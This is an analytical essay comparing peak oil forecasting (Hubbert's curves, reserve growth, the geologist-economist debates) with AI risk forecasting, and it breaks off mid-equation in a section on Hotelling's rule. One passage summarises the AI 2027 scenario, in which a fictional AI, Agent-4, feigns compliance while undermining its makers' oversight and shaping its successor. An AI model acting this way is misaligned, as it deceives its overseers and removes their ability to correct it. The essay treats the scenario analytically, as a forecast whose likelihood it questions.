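# Why peak oil forecasts failed, and what AI risk forecasters can learn from them

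## What peak oil forecasters predicted, and who forecasts AI risk today

Peak oil is the forecast that physical depletion will soon cause world oil production to peak and then decline permanently. Geologists published such forecasts from 1956 until about 2013, and a popular movement adopted them in the last decade of that period. Peakists, who believed that the world peak was near or already past, often expected consequences much worse than expensive petrol. IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* describes a belief in "ruinous decline" after the peak. World production instead rose from 21.7 billion barrels of crude in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018, according to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*.

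AI risk forecasters are the people and groups who publish dates or probabilities for powerful AI and for the harm it may do. Like the peakists, they are technically literate people who extend a curve, read a date off it, and warn of disaster. But peakists forecast that oil production, which had grown for a century, would stop growing, while AI risk forecasters mostly expect AI capabilities to keep growing. Someone who expects a shortage of data or electricity to stall AI progress soon is making the same type of forecast as the peakists, however dangerous they think AI is.

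### Three claims inside peak oil

The peakist case contained three claims, and any of them could fail without the others:

1. Oil is finite.
2. World production will peak by a stated date.
3. The decline after the peak will wreck industrial society.

Hardly anyone disputed that oil is finite. In *Global Oil Depletion*, a review of the evidence for the UK Energy Research Centre, Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues (2009) wrote that both camps expected supply to peak eventually and disagreed mainly about when. The argument was about how fast oil can come out of the ground, and the review warned against picturing a tank running dry. By its account, the world had used less than half of its conventional oil (roughly, the kind that flows to ordinary wells), and the stock of other materials that can yield liquid fuel was much larger.

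Sorrell and colleagues give a physical explanation for why production can fall while so much oil is left. A single field's output rises to a peak or plateau, then declines as pressure drops or water breaks through into the wells. Most of the oil is in a few very large fields. About 110 of the roughly 70,000 fields in production supplied half the world's output in 2007. Explorers tend to find the large fields early, partly because their size makes them easier to find. If a region brings one new field into production each year, each a tenth smaller than the last, total output climbs at first. Eventually the new fields are too small to make up for the decline of the big early ones, and output starts to fall when only about a third of the oil has been produced. The peak can take people by surprise because reserves still seem ample and explorers are still finding fields. Britain's peak in 1999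 was a surprise even though accurate figures for every field were public.

The peak oil forecasters described a real mechanism, and it has operated in many regions. Predicting a date for the world peak also requires an estimate of how much oil there is and some view of how prices, technology and government policy will change in the meantime.

Predicting collapse requires further assumptions that have little to do with geology. Toby Hemenway, a writer who had no doubt that oil was running out, listed some of them in a criticism of the movement's catastrophists. Two were that demand for oil hardly responds to its price, and that people would let their civilization collapse rather than change their habits. Yet the same forecasters often predicted both a peak and a collapse. In 1998 the geologist Colin Campbell, who was then predicting a peak in 2010, told The Christian Science Monitor, in *World's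 Oil May Soon Run Low*, that the next century would be "a turning point for humanity", because billions of people depend on farm machinery for their food. Sorrell and colleagues kept the two questions separate by leaving the consequences of a shortage out of their review.

A hypothetical peakist is certain that oil is finite, gives even odds to a peak within ten years, and puts the chance of collapse after such a peak at one in five. That person should put the chance of a peak within ten years that leads to collapse at one in ten. More evidence that oil is finite can't raise this estimate, because the peakist is already certain of that.

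### Reserves that grow when nobody finds anything

Much of the disagreement over when oil production would peak arose because people meant different things by the amount of oil. Suppose a field originally held 100 million barrels, and its owner has pumped 10 million. At $40 a barrel, the owner can profitably pump another 20 million, but the other 70 million would cost more to extract than they would sell for. The field's reserves are 20 million barrels, since reserves include only known oil that can be produced profitably at present prices with present technology.

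Then the price rises to $80. Injecting gas to push out more of the oil becomes profitable, so reserves grow from 20 million barrels to 35 million. Nobody has discovered any new oil, and the rock holds the same amount as before. If the price falls back, the extra reserves disappear.

Ultimately recoverable resources, or URR, are all the oil that a field or region will ever produce, including past production. Before the price rise, this field's URR would have been estimated at 30 million barrels: the 10 million already pumped plus the 20 million in reserves. After the price rise, the same sum gives 45 million. Geologists use the term "reserve growth" for such increases in the estimates for known fields. Price is only one cause. Sorrell and colleagues also list better knowledge of the rock, better technology and first estimates that were too cautious. In the decade before their review, reserve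 growth appears to have added more to the world's reserves than new discoveries did. URR for a whole region is even less certain, because it must also include fields not yet found. A forecaster who treats today's URR estimate as fixed will tend to predict the peak too early.

Finally, suppose a layer of shale lies beneath the invented field, and geologists have known for decades that it contains oil. The rock's permeability is too low for the oil to flow to an ordinary well, so the shale adds nothing to reserves. Once a company can profitably drill sideways through the layer and crack it with high-pressure fluid, some of that oil becomes reserves too. This is tight oil, also called shale oil.

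Conventional oil is oil that ordinary wells can produce, but forecasters define it differently. Sorrell and colleagues include the light liquids that come up with natural gas and exclude oil sands. Some forecasters also exclude deepwater and polar oil. The definition matters because production of conventional oil can peak while the total supply of liquid fuel keeps growing, so a forecaster who defines the term narrowly enough may correctly predict a peak but wrongly predict a shortage.

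### The alarm of 1919

The geologist M. King Hubbert, the best-known name in peak oil, used a bell-shaped curve in 1956 to forecast the peak of American production. Forecasts of exhaustion are much older. *Oil Scarcity Ideology in US National Security Policy, 1909-1980* (Stern, 2012) starts with David Day of the US Geological Survey, who estimated in 1909 that known American fields held between 10 and 24 billion barrels of recoverable oil. Day thought all the large fields had been discovered and that the country might run out as early as 1935, though he conceded that the estimate was largely conjecture.

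Ten years later the Survey's chief geologist, David White, was gloomier. In *The Unmined Supply of Petroleum in the United States*, White (1919) wrote that American fields had produced about 4.6 billion barrels since 1858 and that about 6.74 billion remained. He called the figure conservative but did not think the final total would be much higher. He expected production to pass its peak "probably within five and possibly within two years". The decline after that might last as long as seventy-five years, he thought, because many pools would take decades to find. A newspaper item headed *Oil for Sixteen Years* simplified his forecast, reporting that the remaining oil equalled about sixteen years' supply at the current rate of use.

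White's paper already contains the main elements of the later peak oil argument: a limited stock, a date, and a danger to the country's "welfare and prosperity". He wanted American companies to respond by acquiring oil concessions abroad. In a 1920 paper, he cited the rising price of oil as further evidence of scarcity. But as Stern points out, the prices of all commodities had risen since 1914, and oil had risen less than the wholesale index. In the same issue of the journal, the economist Alvin Hansen attributed the general rise to inflation of currency and credit.

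The peak did not arrive. As late as 1921, statisticians expected American production to peak at 500 million barrels a year, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *After Petroleum*, but it reached 900 million before the decade ended. Digital History, a teaching site, dates the end of the scare to 1924, when explorers found enormous fields in Texas, Oklahoma and California. By 2021, the United States had produced a total of 239 billion barrels, according to Deming's figures, which is about thirty-five times what White thought was left.

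White mistakenly treated an estimate based on the fields, prices and drilling methods of 1919 as nearly all the oil Americans would ever recover. Many others made the same mistake. Wells (2026), in *This Week in Petroleum History*, mentions a 1922 Geological Survey forecast that the country had twenty years of oil left, and a 1950 report that documented six shortage scares up to then.

Optimists in the later debate relied heavily on this record of false alarms, and pessimists replied that the world's situation was now unprecedented. The record is a good reason to distrust the next predicted date for a peak, but it cannot show that production will never peak or what would happen if it did.

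### Who forecasts AI risk

AI risk forecasters are a more mixed group than the peakists were, and some of them would object to the company they keep here.

The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers questions every month and includes AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. The institute also questions superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Researchers who answer surveys about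 the future of AI also count as AI risk forecasters, though forecasting isn't their job.

Organisations that test AI systems supply much of the data used in AI risk forecasts. The best-known measurement is the time horizon, from one such organisation, METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

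Scenario writers go further and describe the future as a series of dated events. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has since publicly revised its dates. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The definition is unusually concrete: an AI company has reached this milestone when it would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

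Amateurs and professionals also argue over the numbers on forums. When *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter placed their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked their figures and found that this wasn't accurate. They added that their views were not very stable on reflection.

These people disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

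### The same split for AI

The case for worrying about AI also consists of three claims: powerful AI is possible, it will arrive by a stated date, and it will probably do great harm. Not every AI risk forecaster believes all three. For example, a group that only measures what AI systems can do doesn't have to believe that AI will probably do great harm.

The premise that powerful AI is possible was at first weaker than the premise that oil is finite. A finite planet holds a finite amount of oil, but no argument that simple guarantees that a machine can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Sceptics could once dispute the AI premise on those grounds, but by late 2026 the capabilities of AI systems have made it much harder to dispute.

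AI forecasters predict what AI systems will be able to do and when. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a contributor to the scenario, describes steadily better agents in 2025 and 2026, coding agents that speed up AI research itself in 2027, and superintelligence by early 2028. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the AI 2027 forecasters wrote in January 2026 that they had never been confident that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would arrive in 2027. The dates in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a deliberate slowdown would not make them wrong.

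The claim about harm is a consequence forecast, meaning that it predicts what will follow from an event, as the peakists' forecast of collapse did. In *AI 2027*, a fictional system called Agent-4 turns against its makers. It pretends to comply while it starts to undermine their oversight and shape its successor. For that to happen, training must fail to give the system the goals its makers intended, and the shrinking number of people in charge must fail to stop it. A forecaster can be exactly right about when AI will write all of a company's software and still be wrong about both failures. A dated scenario can show how such a disaster might unfold, but not how likely it is.

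The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) introduces a round of the panel with separate questions on when artificial general intelligence will arrive, how long METR's time horizon will be in the near term, and how AI will affect human society overall. A panellist can forecast an early arrival and still expect the overall impact to be good.

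## Hubbert's forecast and the American peak, 1956 to 1974

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, then a senior geologist at Shell's research company, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that American oil production would probably peak in about ten to fifteen years. Few people believed him. Production peaked in 1970. Proponents of peak oil cited this success for the next half century, but it owed less to his bell-shaped curve than most of them thought.

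### The curve on graph paper

Hubbert's *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) began with growth rates. American crude output had grown by 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings multiply production about a thousandfold, so no finite resource can support that kind of growth for long. Rapid growth also makes the past a poor guide to the future. Americans took eighty years to produce the first half of the 53 billion barrels they had pumped by the end of 1955, and sixteen to produce the second.

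Hubbert then used two facts about any finite resource. Production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. On a graph of yearly production against time, the area under the curve is the total amount produced, so the area under the complete curve is the URR.

Hubbert based his URR on other geologists' estimates. Lewis Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey had estimated 110 billion barrels for the land area of the United States. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. His total of 150 billion was close to the geologist Wallace Pratt's estimate, which came to 144 billion after Hubbert converted it to crude oil alone.

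Hubbert then drew the production curve on graph paper. Each rectangle on the paper represented 25 billion barrels, so the whole curve had to enclose six rectangles. Past production already filled a little more than two. Output was still rising, so the peak had to come later, but Hubbert also had to leave room for a long decline as the fields ran down. He found it almost impossible to draw a curve that met these conditions and didn't peak in about 1965. In case his URR was too low, he drew a second curve with another 50 billion barrels, an amount he compared to eight East Texas fields. This moved the peak only to about 1970.

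A rough calculation gives similar dates. Half of 150 billion barrels is 75 billion, and Americans had already produced 52.5 billion. At about 2.6 billion barrels a year, they would reach the halfway point in roughly nine years, around the end of 1964. With a total of 200 billion barrels and slightly higher output, the halfway point comes in about 1973. Hubbert's second curve peaked a little before that because it wasn't symmetrical. Richard Duncan made this point in an Oil & Gas Journal letter, *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*, and concluded that Hubbert had not used the bell-curve equation in 1956.

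Hubbert did consider better technology. Producers were recovering only about a third of the oil underground, and he expected that share to rise. But he thought it would rise too slowly to delay the peak, and would mostly make the decline afterwards less steep.

### The equation of 1962

The equation came in Hubbert's 1962 report for the National Academy of Sciences. The physicist Alfred Cavallo explains it in Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert’s model* (2005). Hubbert assumed that cumulative production follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that the Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst had devised for population growth:

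Q(t) = Qmax / (1 + a·exp(bt))

Here Q(t) is all the oil produced up to time t, Qmax is the URR, and t is measured in years from a chosen base year. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to past production. Since b is negative, the exponential term shrinks over time and Q(t) approaches Qmax.

The slope of this S-shape is yearly production, P, and plotting it against time gives the symmetrical bell now called the Hubbert curve. The same equation can also be written as:

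P = |b| · Q · (1 − Q/Qmax)

In other words, yearly production is proportional to the oil already produced multiplied by the fraction still left. At first nearly everything is left, so production grows exponentially at the rate |b|. Later the shrinking remainder matters more. The product is largest when exactly half the oil is gone, which gives the height of the peak:

Pmax = Qmax · |b| / 4

Half the oil is gone when a·exp(bt) equals 1, so the peak comes this many years after the base year:

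tmax = ln(a) / |b|

Hubbert fitted the curve to American production from 1911 to 1961. He got a Qmax of 170 billion barrels and a value of 46.8 for a, with 1910.5 as the base year. The article prints b as −0.687, which must be a misprint, because that value would put the peak in 1916 at 29 billion barrels a year. With b at −0.0687, the peak comes 56 years after the base year, in mid-1966, at 2.9 billion barrels a year.

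The actual peak came about four years later and was somewhat higher. Deming gives 3.5 billion barrels for the whole country in 1970, and the American Physical Society's *Pedagogical Energy Modeling* gives 3.3 billion for the lower 48 states, which exclude Alaska and Hawaii. Hubbert had allowed for some error. He thought the URR might be as high as 225 billion barrels and gave a range of 1967 to 1973 for the peak.

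### Many curves fit the same history

By 1962 Hubbert believed he could estimate the URR from past production instead of relying on other people's estimates. Cavallo tested this by reconstructing Hubbert's data and refitting the equation with values of Qmax from 150 to 600 billion barrels. The fits were almost equally good, with r² (which is 1 for a perfect fit) ranging only from 0.9991 to 0.9946. Hubbert's data alone could not have shown whether the country would eventually produce 150 billion barrels or 600 billion.

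This follows from the equation. While Q is small compared with Qmax, the term in brackets stays close to 1, so changing Qmax hardly affects the curve. Forecasters can estimate the URR well from the data only once depletion has noticeably slowed growth, and even then they have to know that depletion caused the slowdown.

The best fit in Cavallo's exercise was 150 billion barrels, which gives a peak in 1964. He argues that Hubbert was right to reject it. American producers in 1962 were pumping 7.1 million barrels a day and could have produced another 3.6 million from idle wells, so a physical limit two years away was implausible. But that argument depends on knowing about the idle wells, which the curve doesn't show.

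The forecast also depends on the choice of bell curve. Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* (2000) defends Hubbert's method, within limits, but shows how unstable it is before a peak. One way to forecast is to find the inflection point, the year when production is rising fastest, and calculate the rest of the curve from it. The article did this with a Hubbert curve and with a Gauss curve, the bell curve of the normal distribution. The two curves look almost identical when drawn with the same peak.

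| Assumed inflection year | Hubbert curve: peak | Hubbert curve: URR (billion barrels) | Gauss curve: peak | Gauss curve: URR (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1967 | 150 | about 1980 | 250 |
| 1952 | 1970 | 175 | 1983 | 275 |
| 1956 | 1975 | 230 | 1990 | 360 |

In 1956 Hubbert placed the inflection point at about 1952. With that inflection point, a Hubbert curve peaks in exactly 1970 and a Gauss curve in 1983. According to the article, there was no reason to prefer the Hubbert curve in advance, and the one theoretical argument it mentions favours the Gauss curve. It concludes that Hubbert's forecast depended more on his knowledge of discoveries and the ultimately recoverable resource (URR) than on the shape of the curve.

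### Why the peak came on time

Hubbert's date was more reliable than his URR because demand was growing so fast. Cavallo reports that American demand for oil rose by 4.7 percent a year in the 1950s and about 3.9 percent in the 1960s. When consumption grows that quickly, even a large extra stock of oil doesn't last long. Cavallo calculates that a URR of 350 billion barrels, about twice Hubbert's figure, would have delayed the peak only to 1982. Fast growth also left less time for new technology or political upheaval to upset the forecast.

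Hubbert's URR was also reasonable for the purpose. He reviewed fourteen estimates published between 1956 and 1961, and half of them lay between 145 and 200 billion barrels. Four were above 300 billion. The discovery records supported the lower figures because explorers had found about five large fields a year in the late 1940s, but only about one a year in the 1950s. The country has since produced more than 200 billion barrels, so Hubbert's figure was too low as an estimate of all the oil Americans would ever recover. Cavallo argues that Qmax should never have had that meaning. The date of the peak depended on the oil that producers could easily reach during the forecast period, and much of the later oil came slowly from old fields or from deep water that nobody could yet drill.

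Politics also helped Hubbert's forecast. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil, told producers how much they could pump, and other states had similar bodies. These quotas kept prices stable and far above the cost of production, and left a reserve of idle wells to meet rising demand. The regulators also needed good data, which Hubbert could use.

The quotas would not have worked without some control over foreign oil. Cavallo writes in the second part of his article that importers in the late 1950s could land oil on the East Coast for 60 to 70 percent less than the cost of American crude. American consumption rose from 8.8 to 10 million barrels a day between 1956 and 1961, while domestic production stayed below 7.1 million. In March 1959 the Eisenhower administration imposed mandatory limits on imports, and domestic production began to grow again. Cavallo thinks that without those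 limits, American production would effectively have peaked in 1957, with plenty of oil still in the ground.

But he also thinks that the peak would have come earlier without any imports. American producers could not have kept up with demand, and prices would have risen until people used less. Imports filled the gap, supplying about 21 percent of demand in 1970 and 27 percent in 1972. The 1970 date therefore depended on a trade policy that let in some cheap foreign oil, but not enough to ruin domestic producers. Hubbert's equation has no term for any of this, and Cavallo suggests treating it as an economic model that works only under certain market conditions.

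Kaufmann and Cleveland (2001), in *Oil Production in the Lower 48 States*, put some of these factors into a statistical model. Real oil prices, average production costs and the Texas quotas accounted for most of the variation in output between 1938 and 1991. This is strong evidence that geology alone didn't produce the bell-shaped curve. Geology still affects the model through average production costs, which tend to rise as drillers use up the easy oil.

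The best evidence for Hubbert comes from the years after 1973. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, raised the price of oil far above the American domestic price, yet American production kept falling, though more slowly than his curve implied. Low prices alone can't have caused the peak if much higher prices failed to reverse it. Production kept falling partly because companies could still find and produce oil more cheaply abroad, but by Cavallo's account they had also used up the American oil that was easiest to reach with the technology of the time.

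Hubbert also applied his method to American natural gas. His model gave a URR of 1,000 trillion cubic feet and a peak in about 1976, and gas production did peak in the 1970s. But federal regulators had held the price of gas sold across state lines far below the price of oil with the same energy content, so producers had little reason to look for more. After the price at the well rose nearly sixfold between 1973 and 1983, production eventually stabilised. By 2005 it was about twice what Hubbert's model had forecast.

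### The forecast for the world

The 1956 paper also forecast world production. Hubbert put the world's URR at 1,250 billion barrels and drew a curve that peaked in about 2000, at two and a half times the rate of production at the time he wrote. *Hubbert peak theory*, an archived encyclopedia article, puts that peak at about 12 billion barrels a year.

The world reached that rate more than thirty years early. In 1974 Hubbert told Congress, in *Testimony to Hearing on the National Energy Conservation Policy Act of 1974*, that the world had produced 233 billion barrels by 1970, half of it since 1960. That is an average of almost 12 billion barrels a year over the decade. By then his high estimate of the world's URR was 2,100 billion barrels, and his new forecast peak was 37 billion barrels a year, about three times the old one. He still expected the peak in about 2000, but production didn't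 peak then.

The conditions that had helped Hubbert in the United States didn't hold for the world. Cavallo reports that world demand fell by about 16 percent between 1978 and 1983, after the Iranian Revolution pushed prices up, and grew by only 1.2 percent a year between 1990 and 2002. With such slow growth, the date of a peak depends much more on the URR, and the world's URR was much harder to estimate. In 1956 Hubbert had called his figure for the Middle East a rough order of magnitude. The world also has no foreign supplier to make up a shortfall at a stable price, as the United States had in the 1960s.

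### Illinois and the second peak

Hubbert knew that production doesn't have to follow a single bell curve. He wrote in his 1956 paper that it passes through "one or several maxima" before returning to zero, and he repeated the point to Congress in 1974.

Hubbert's own example was Illinois. Glacial debris covers almost the whole state, so early explorers had to rely on the few places where rock showed at the surface. They found most of the oil they could locate this way in about five years, starting in 1905, and production then declined for a quarter of a century. In 1937 explorers began to use the seismograph, which let them map the rock beneath the debris. Production rose to a second peak in 1940, much higher than the first. A forecaster who fitted a bell curve to Illinois's production in 1936 would have concluded that the state had little oil left to produce. Hubbert worked out from the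 state's estimated URR that a third cycle was still to come.

Deming argues that if a curve can have several peaks, a single bell curve has no predictive value, because nobody can know whether another peak will follow. He points out that Ohio, Hubbert's other example, exceeded its 1890s production peak in 2019, a year after the United States as a whole exceeded its 1970 peak.

Defenders of the method have a partial answer. According to the journal's 2000 article, the curve suits large regions with many fields, where individual ups and downs cancel out, and Illinois and Ohio have too few fields. But this cancelling depends on production in each field rising and falling independently. A new technology can raise production in many fields at once, as the seismograph did in Illinois, and adding more fields doesn't average that away.

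Deming is right that fitting a single bell curve can't rule out a second peak. He goes too far in denying the method any value, since American production did fall for 38 years after 1970. Hubbert's forecast was useful for planning for 1975 or 1990, but it was a bad basis for claims about how much oil Americans would ever produce.

### The charge of ideology

Deming thinks Hubbert ignored the lesson of Illinois because of his politics. In the 1930s Hubbert was a leading member of the technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run the economy in place of the market. He wrote the movement's manual in 1934, and it already included a bell-shaped curve for the exploitation of all minerals. Deming calls him an unapologetic technocrat to the end of his life and quotes a 1983 interview in which Hubbert claimed that metals can be used only once. That was false, since metals can be recycled.

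Ingebritsen and Manga (2023), in *M. King Hubbert*, confirm that Hubbert co-founded Technocracy Incorporated in 1932, but report that his interest had declined by the end of the decade, when he decided the movement was getting nowhere. Deming has strong political views too. In his paper, he defends free markets at length, dismisses the alternatives to oil as "fruitless", and expects nuclear power to bring about the final peak.

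Hubbert's distrust of markets may have led him to underrate how much high prices can increase supply, but his URR for the United States came from Weeks and Pratt, oil-company geologists with no obvious interest in technocracy. Deming's favourite counterexample, Richard Gonzalez's 1957 criticism of Hubbert, doesn't settle the matter either. Gonzalez wrote that estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low, and cited a government figure of 300 billion as reasonable. He was right about the lower estimates, but 300 billion barrels in Hubbert's model would have given a peak between 1973 and 1982, further from the actual peak than the date Hubbert got with 200 billion.

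### One success becomes a proof

Most American drivers did not notice the 1970 peak, because imports replaced the missing oil. After the Arab embargo of October 1973, oil prices quadrupled and queues formed at petrol stations. The exporters had plenty of oil and imposed the embargo for political reasons, but it made Hubbert's warning seem urgent. According to the policy magazine Resources, it ended the public's lack of interest in oil supply. In 1975 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences adopted a low estimate of the oil Americans had left to find.

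The official estimates of the US Geological Survey, where Hubbert had worked since 1964, were much higher than his. Its director, Vincent McKelvey, believed that human ingenuity could enlarge resources by an unpredictable amount. Ingebritsen and Manga write that by the mid-1970s the official figures appeared grossly optimistic and that this contributed to McKelvey's departure. Deming blames politics for the departure and notes that the journal Science described the forced resignation as "tantamount to a firing".

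The 1970 peak was good evidence that Hubbert had judged American discoveries well, but it could not show that the same curve would work for the world, or that the decline would be permanent. His forecast had passed one test, in one country, with the higher of his two URR figures, while his main estimate had pointed to 1965. Admirers now treated the peak as confirmation of the whole theory, and the National Academy's tribute to Hubbert, published after his death, called it a "mathematical proof".

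By 1977 the White House had accepted Hubbert's theory. In a New York Times column that April, cited by Deming, Anthony Lewis remarked on how new it was for the government to base its policy on Hubbert's thesis. According to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*, officials also used his forecasts as a reason to deny subsidies to domestic exploration companies, arguing that there was no point in paying them to look for oil that wasn't there.

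Two weeks after Lewis's column, President Jimmy Carter told Americans in a televised address that oil and natural gas were "simply running out". Hubbert had been more careful in his 1956 paper. He wrote that a peak did not mean the country would soon be without liquid fuel, which could be made from more abundant fossil fuels, and he looked to nuclear power for the long run. Carter also said that world oil production could probably keep rising for another six or eight years, which put the peak between 1983 and 1985. Using his high estimate, Hubbert had given Congress a date at least fifteen years later, which was wrong by a smaller margin.

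## Geologists against economists, 1973 to 1998

Vincent McKelvey's departure from the Geological Survey did not settle his argument with Hubbert. For the next twenty years, geologists mostly asked how much oil was left to find, while economists mostly thought that question unanswerable and asked what the next barrel would cost. The division was not strict, since McKelvey was a geologist who reasoned like the economists. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 tested both views. The economists were broadly right about how people would respond to high prices, but their forecasts of the price itself were very inaccurate.

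### Oil has to be found first

In April 1997 the *Oil & Gas Journal* printed the geologists' and economists' cases in the same issue. *Better Understanding Urged For Rapidly Depleting Reserves* (Campbell, 1997) based the geologists' case on the gap between discovery and production. By Campbell's figures, explorers were finding less than 6 billion barrels of conventional oil a year, while the world was producing 24 billion. Discovery had peaked in the 1960s, and 90 percent of production came from fields more than twenty years old. Companies can't produce oil that nobody has found, so production would eventually have to decline as discovery had.

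Campbell did not expect better technology or higher prices to change this, since neither increases the amount of oil in the ground. Explorers had become steadily more efficient but were still finding less oil, because they had found most of the large fields early. The US Energy Information Administration (1997) saw the same pattern in the American record, which is the longest and most thorough.

Campbell's discovery figures depended on how he dated revisions to reserve estimates. Suppose a company finds a field in 1960, estimates that it holds 100 million recoverable barrels, and raises the estimate to 150 million in 1990. Published tables would show 50 million barrels of new reserves in 1990. Campbell would credit all 150 million to 1960, because the added oil was part of the original discovery and companies usually start with cautious estimates. That is the right way to measure what exploration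 finds, but it makes recent years look worse than they were, because estimates for newer fields have had less time to be revised upward.

Campbell also had good reason to distrust the published tables. In 1996, 43 countries reported exactly the same reserves as the year before, despite having pumped oil in the meantime. In 1988 Venezuela doubled its reserves by including 20 billion barrels of heavy oil that geologists had known about for years. This raised the country's OPEC production quota, and other members responded with huge increases of their own that did not reflect new discoveries.

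### Reserves as inventory

The economists' view goes back at least to 1933, when Erich Zimmermann wrote, in a passage Deming quotes, that the word resource is "an expression of appraisal". On this view a mineral becomes a resource when people want it and know how to get it, so new knowledge can create resources. McKelvey made a similar argument in 1959. But the argument doesn't provide an estimate of how much oil to expect. *Resources* describes how shocked Americans were in the 1970s to learn that the country might have much less oil than the "over 400 billion barrels" of earlier estimates.

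Morris Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the idea furthest. He compared reserves to a shop's inventory. A baker with one day's bread on the shelves isn't about to run out forever, and an oil company with fifteen years of reserves has not yet paid to develop more. According to *Oil Resource Wealth of the Middle East* (Adelman, 1992), the countries outside the Middle East and the communist bloc had 89 billion barrels of reserves in 1960, produced 280 billion over the next thirty years, and then had 263 billion left.

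Adelman's Middle Eastern example was weaker. At the end of 1984, the Geological Survey had estimated a 5 percent chance that at least 199 billion barrels remained to be discovered and developed there. By the end of 1989 the region's proved reserves had grown by 289 billion barrels, which Adelman presented as a very unlikely event that had happened within five years. But this was the period of the quota contest that Campbell described, and even Adelman and Lynch (1997) conceded in *Fixed View Of Resource Limits Creates Undue Pessimism* that some OPEC countries may have inflated their reserves. The figures for the rest of the world are more reliable, because companies had already pumped and sold most of that oil.

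Adelman agreed with the geologists that the largest fields come first and that this should make oil more expensive to develop. But he thought growing knowledge pushed costs down, and that only the cost of adding new reserves could show which effect was stronger. *Mineral Depletion, with Special Reference to Petroleum* (Adelman 1990) reported that this cost had been stable worldwide since 1955. This is a good reply to Campbell. If new fields were getting too small to matter, companies would have had to work the old ones ever more intensively, and the cost of development should have climbed steeply, but Adelman and Lynch reported that it had fallen.

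Adelman's slogan that minerals are inexhaustible was less helpful. He meant that people will stop paying for oil before they extract the last barrel, which is true, but production could still peak early. A peakist reply, Resilience's *We will never run out of oil* (2014), called the slogan "almost meaningless". Production would peak if new reserves began to cost more than buyers would pay, and stable costs in the past can't rule that out. Adelman and Lynch admitted that no law guarantees that new knowledge will keep offsetting depletion, yet in the same article they called resource limits "a phantom".

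### What a high price does, and how long it takes

If the price of oil doubles and stays there, people at first use only slightly less, because they still own the same cars and boilers. Over the following years they replace them with more efficient ones. To measure this delay, the economist Dermot Gately, in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (1986), estimated the price elasticity of oil demand in six rich countries. Price elasticity is roughly the percentage change in demand when the price rises by 1 percent. For the United States it was −0.05 in the first year and −0.37 in the long run. With incomes unchanged, doubling the price would therefore cut American demand by about 3 percent in the first year and 23 percent eventually. For West Germany the same calculation gives 13 percent and 50 percent.

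Some users switch to other fuels, and electricity companies find this easiest. Most of the fall in American oil use up to 1985 was in the heavy fuel oil that power stations burn. Americans used almost as much petrol and jet fuel in 1985 as at the previous peak in 1978.

Supply responds fastest in fields already in production. Adelman wrote that drilling a well took two weeks in the United States and two months in the Middle East, and that most of the reserves added in any year came from existing fields. Higher prices also pay for methods that recover more oil from these fields. New fields take much longer. Adelman and Lynch disputed estimates that a new field typically took eight to ten years, because they thought these overlooked small fields close to existing pipelines. A fifth of British output in 1995 came from fields found before 1980 but developed only after 1990.

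The slowest response comes from costlier sources such as oil sands and liquid fuel made from coal. Gately thought it could take three decades or more to build enough capacity from these sources to limit the price of oil. Estimates of their costs also rose sharply in the late 1970s as engineers learned more about them. In 1997, Adelman and Lynch could still report only recently announced projects for oil sands and heavy oil, and tight oil became important more than a decade later.

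Because of these delays, the response also continues after the price has fallen. A company that has paid for an offshore platform will keep pumping as long as the oil sells for more than the platform's running costs, and a family that has insulated its house won't remove the insulation.

High prices don't always increase supply, however. Forecasters expected too much extra oil after 1973. In *Lessons of an Oil Market Analyst*, Michael Lynch (2019), Adelman's co-author in 1997, explained that taxes absorbed much of the new revenue, the investment boom drove up drilling costs, and governments' growing control over their oil pushed investment away from the Middle East towards places where each dollar produced far less. Adelman reported that Saudi Arabia cut the number of oil wells it drilled by two-thirds during the 1970s, because cartel members keep prices high by producing less.

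The decline in American oil output after 1970 remains the geologists' best example. Output outside Alaska was 25 percent lower in 1985 than in 1970, despite much higher prices. *Methods of forecasting future oil supply* (Brandt, 2009) points out that this output had grown from 1947 to 1970, while real prices were falling.

### Hotelling's rule

Many economists expected oil prices to rise for a theoretical reason as well. In 1931 Harold Hotelling considered an owner who can either sell a barrel now and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If the barrel's value grows more slowly than money in the bank, owners will sell now, which lowers today's price and leaves less oil for the future. If it grows faster, they will wait, which raises today's price. The market settles only when the profit on a barrel rises at the rate of interest. In the simplest case, where the cost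 of extraction doesn't change, this gives:

P(t) − c = (P(0) − c) · (1 + r)^t

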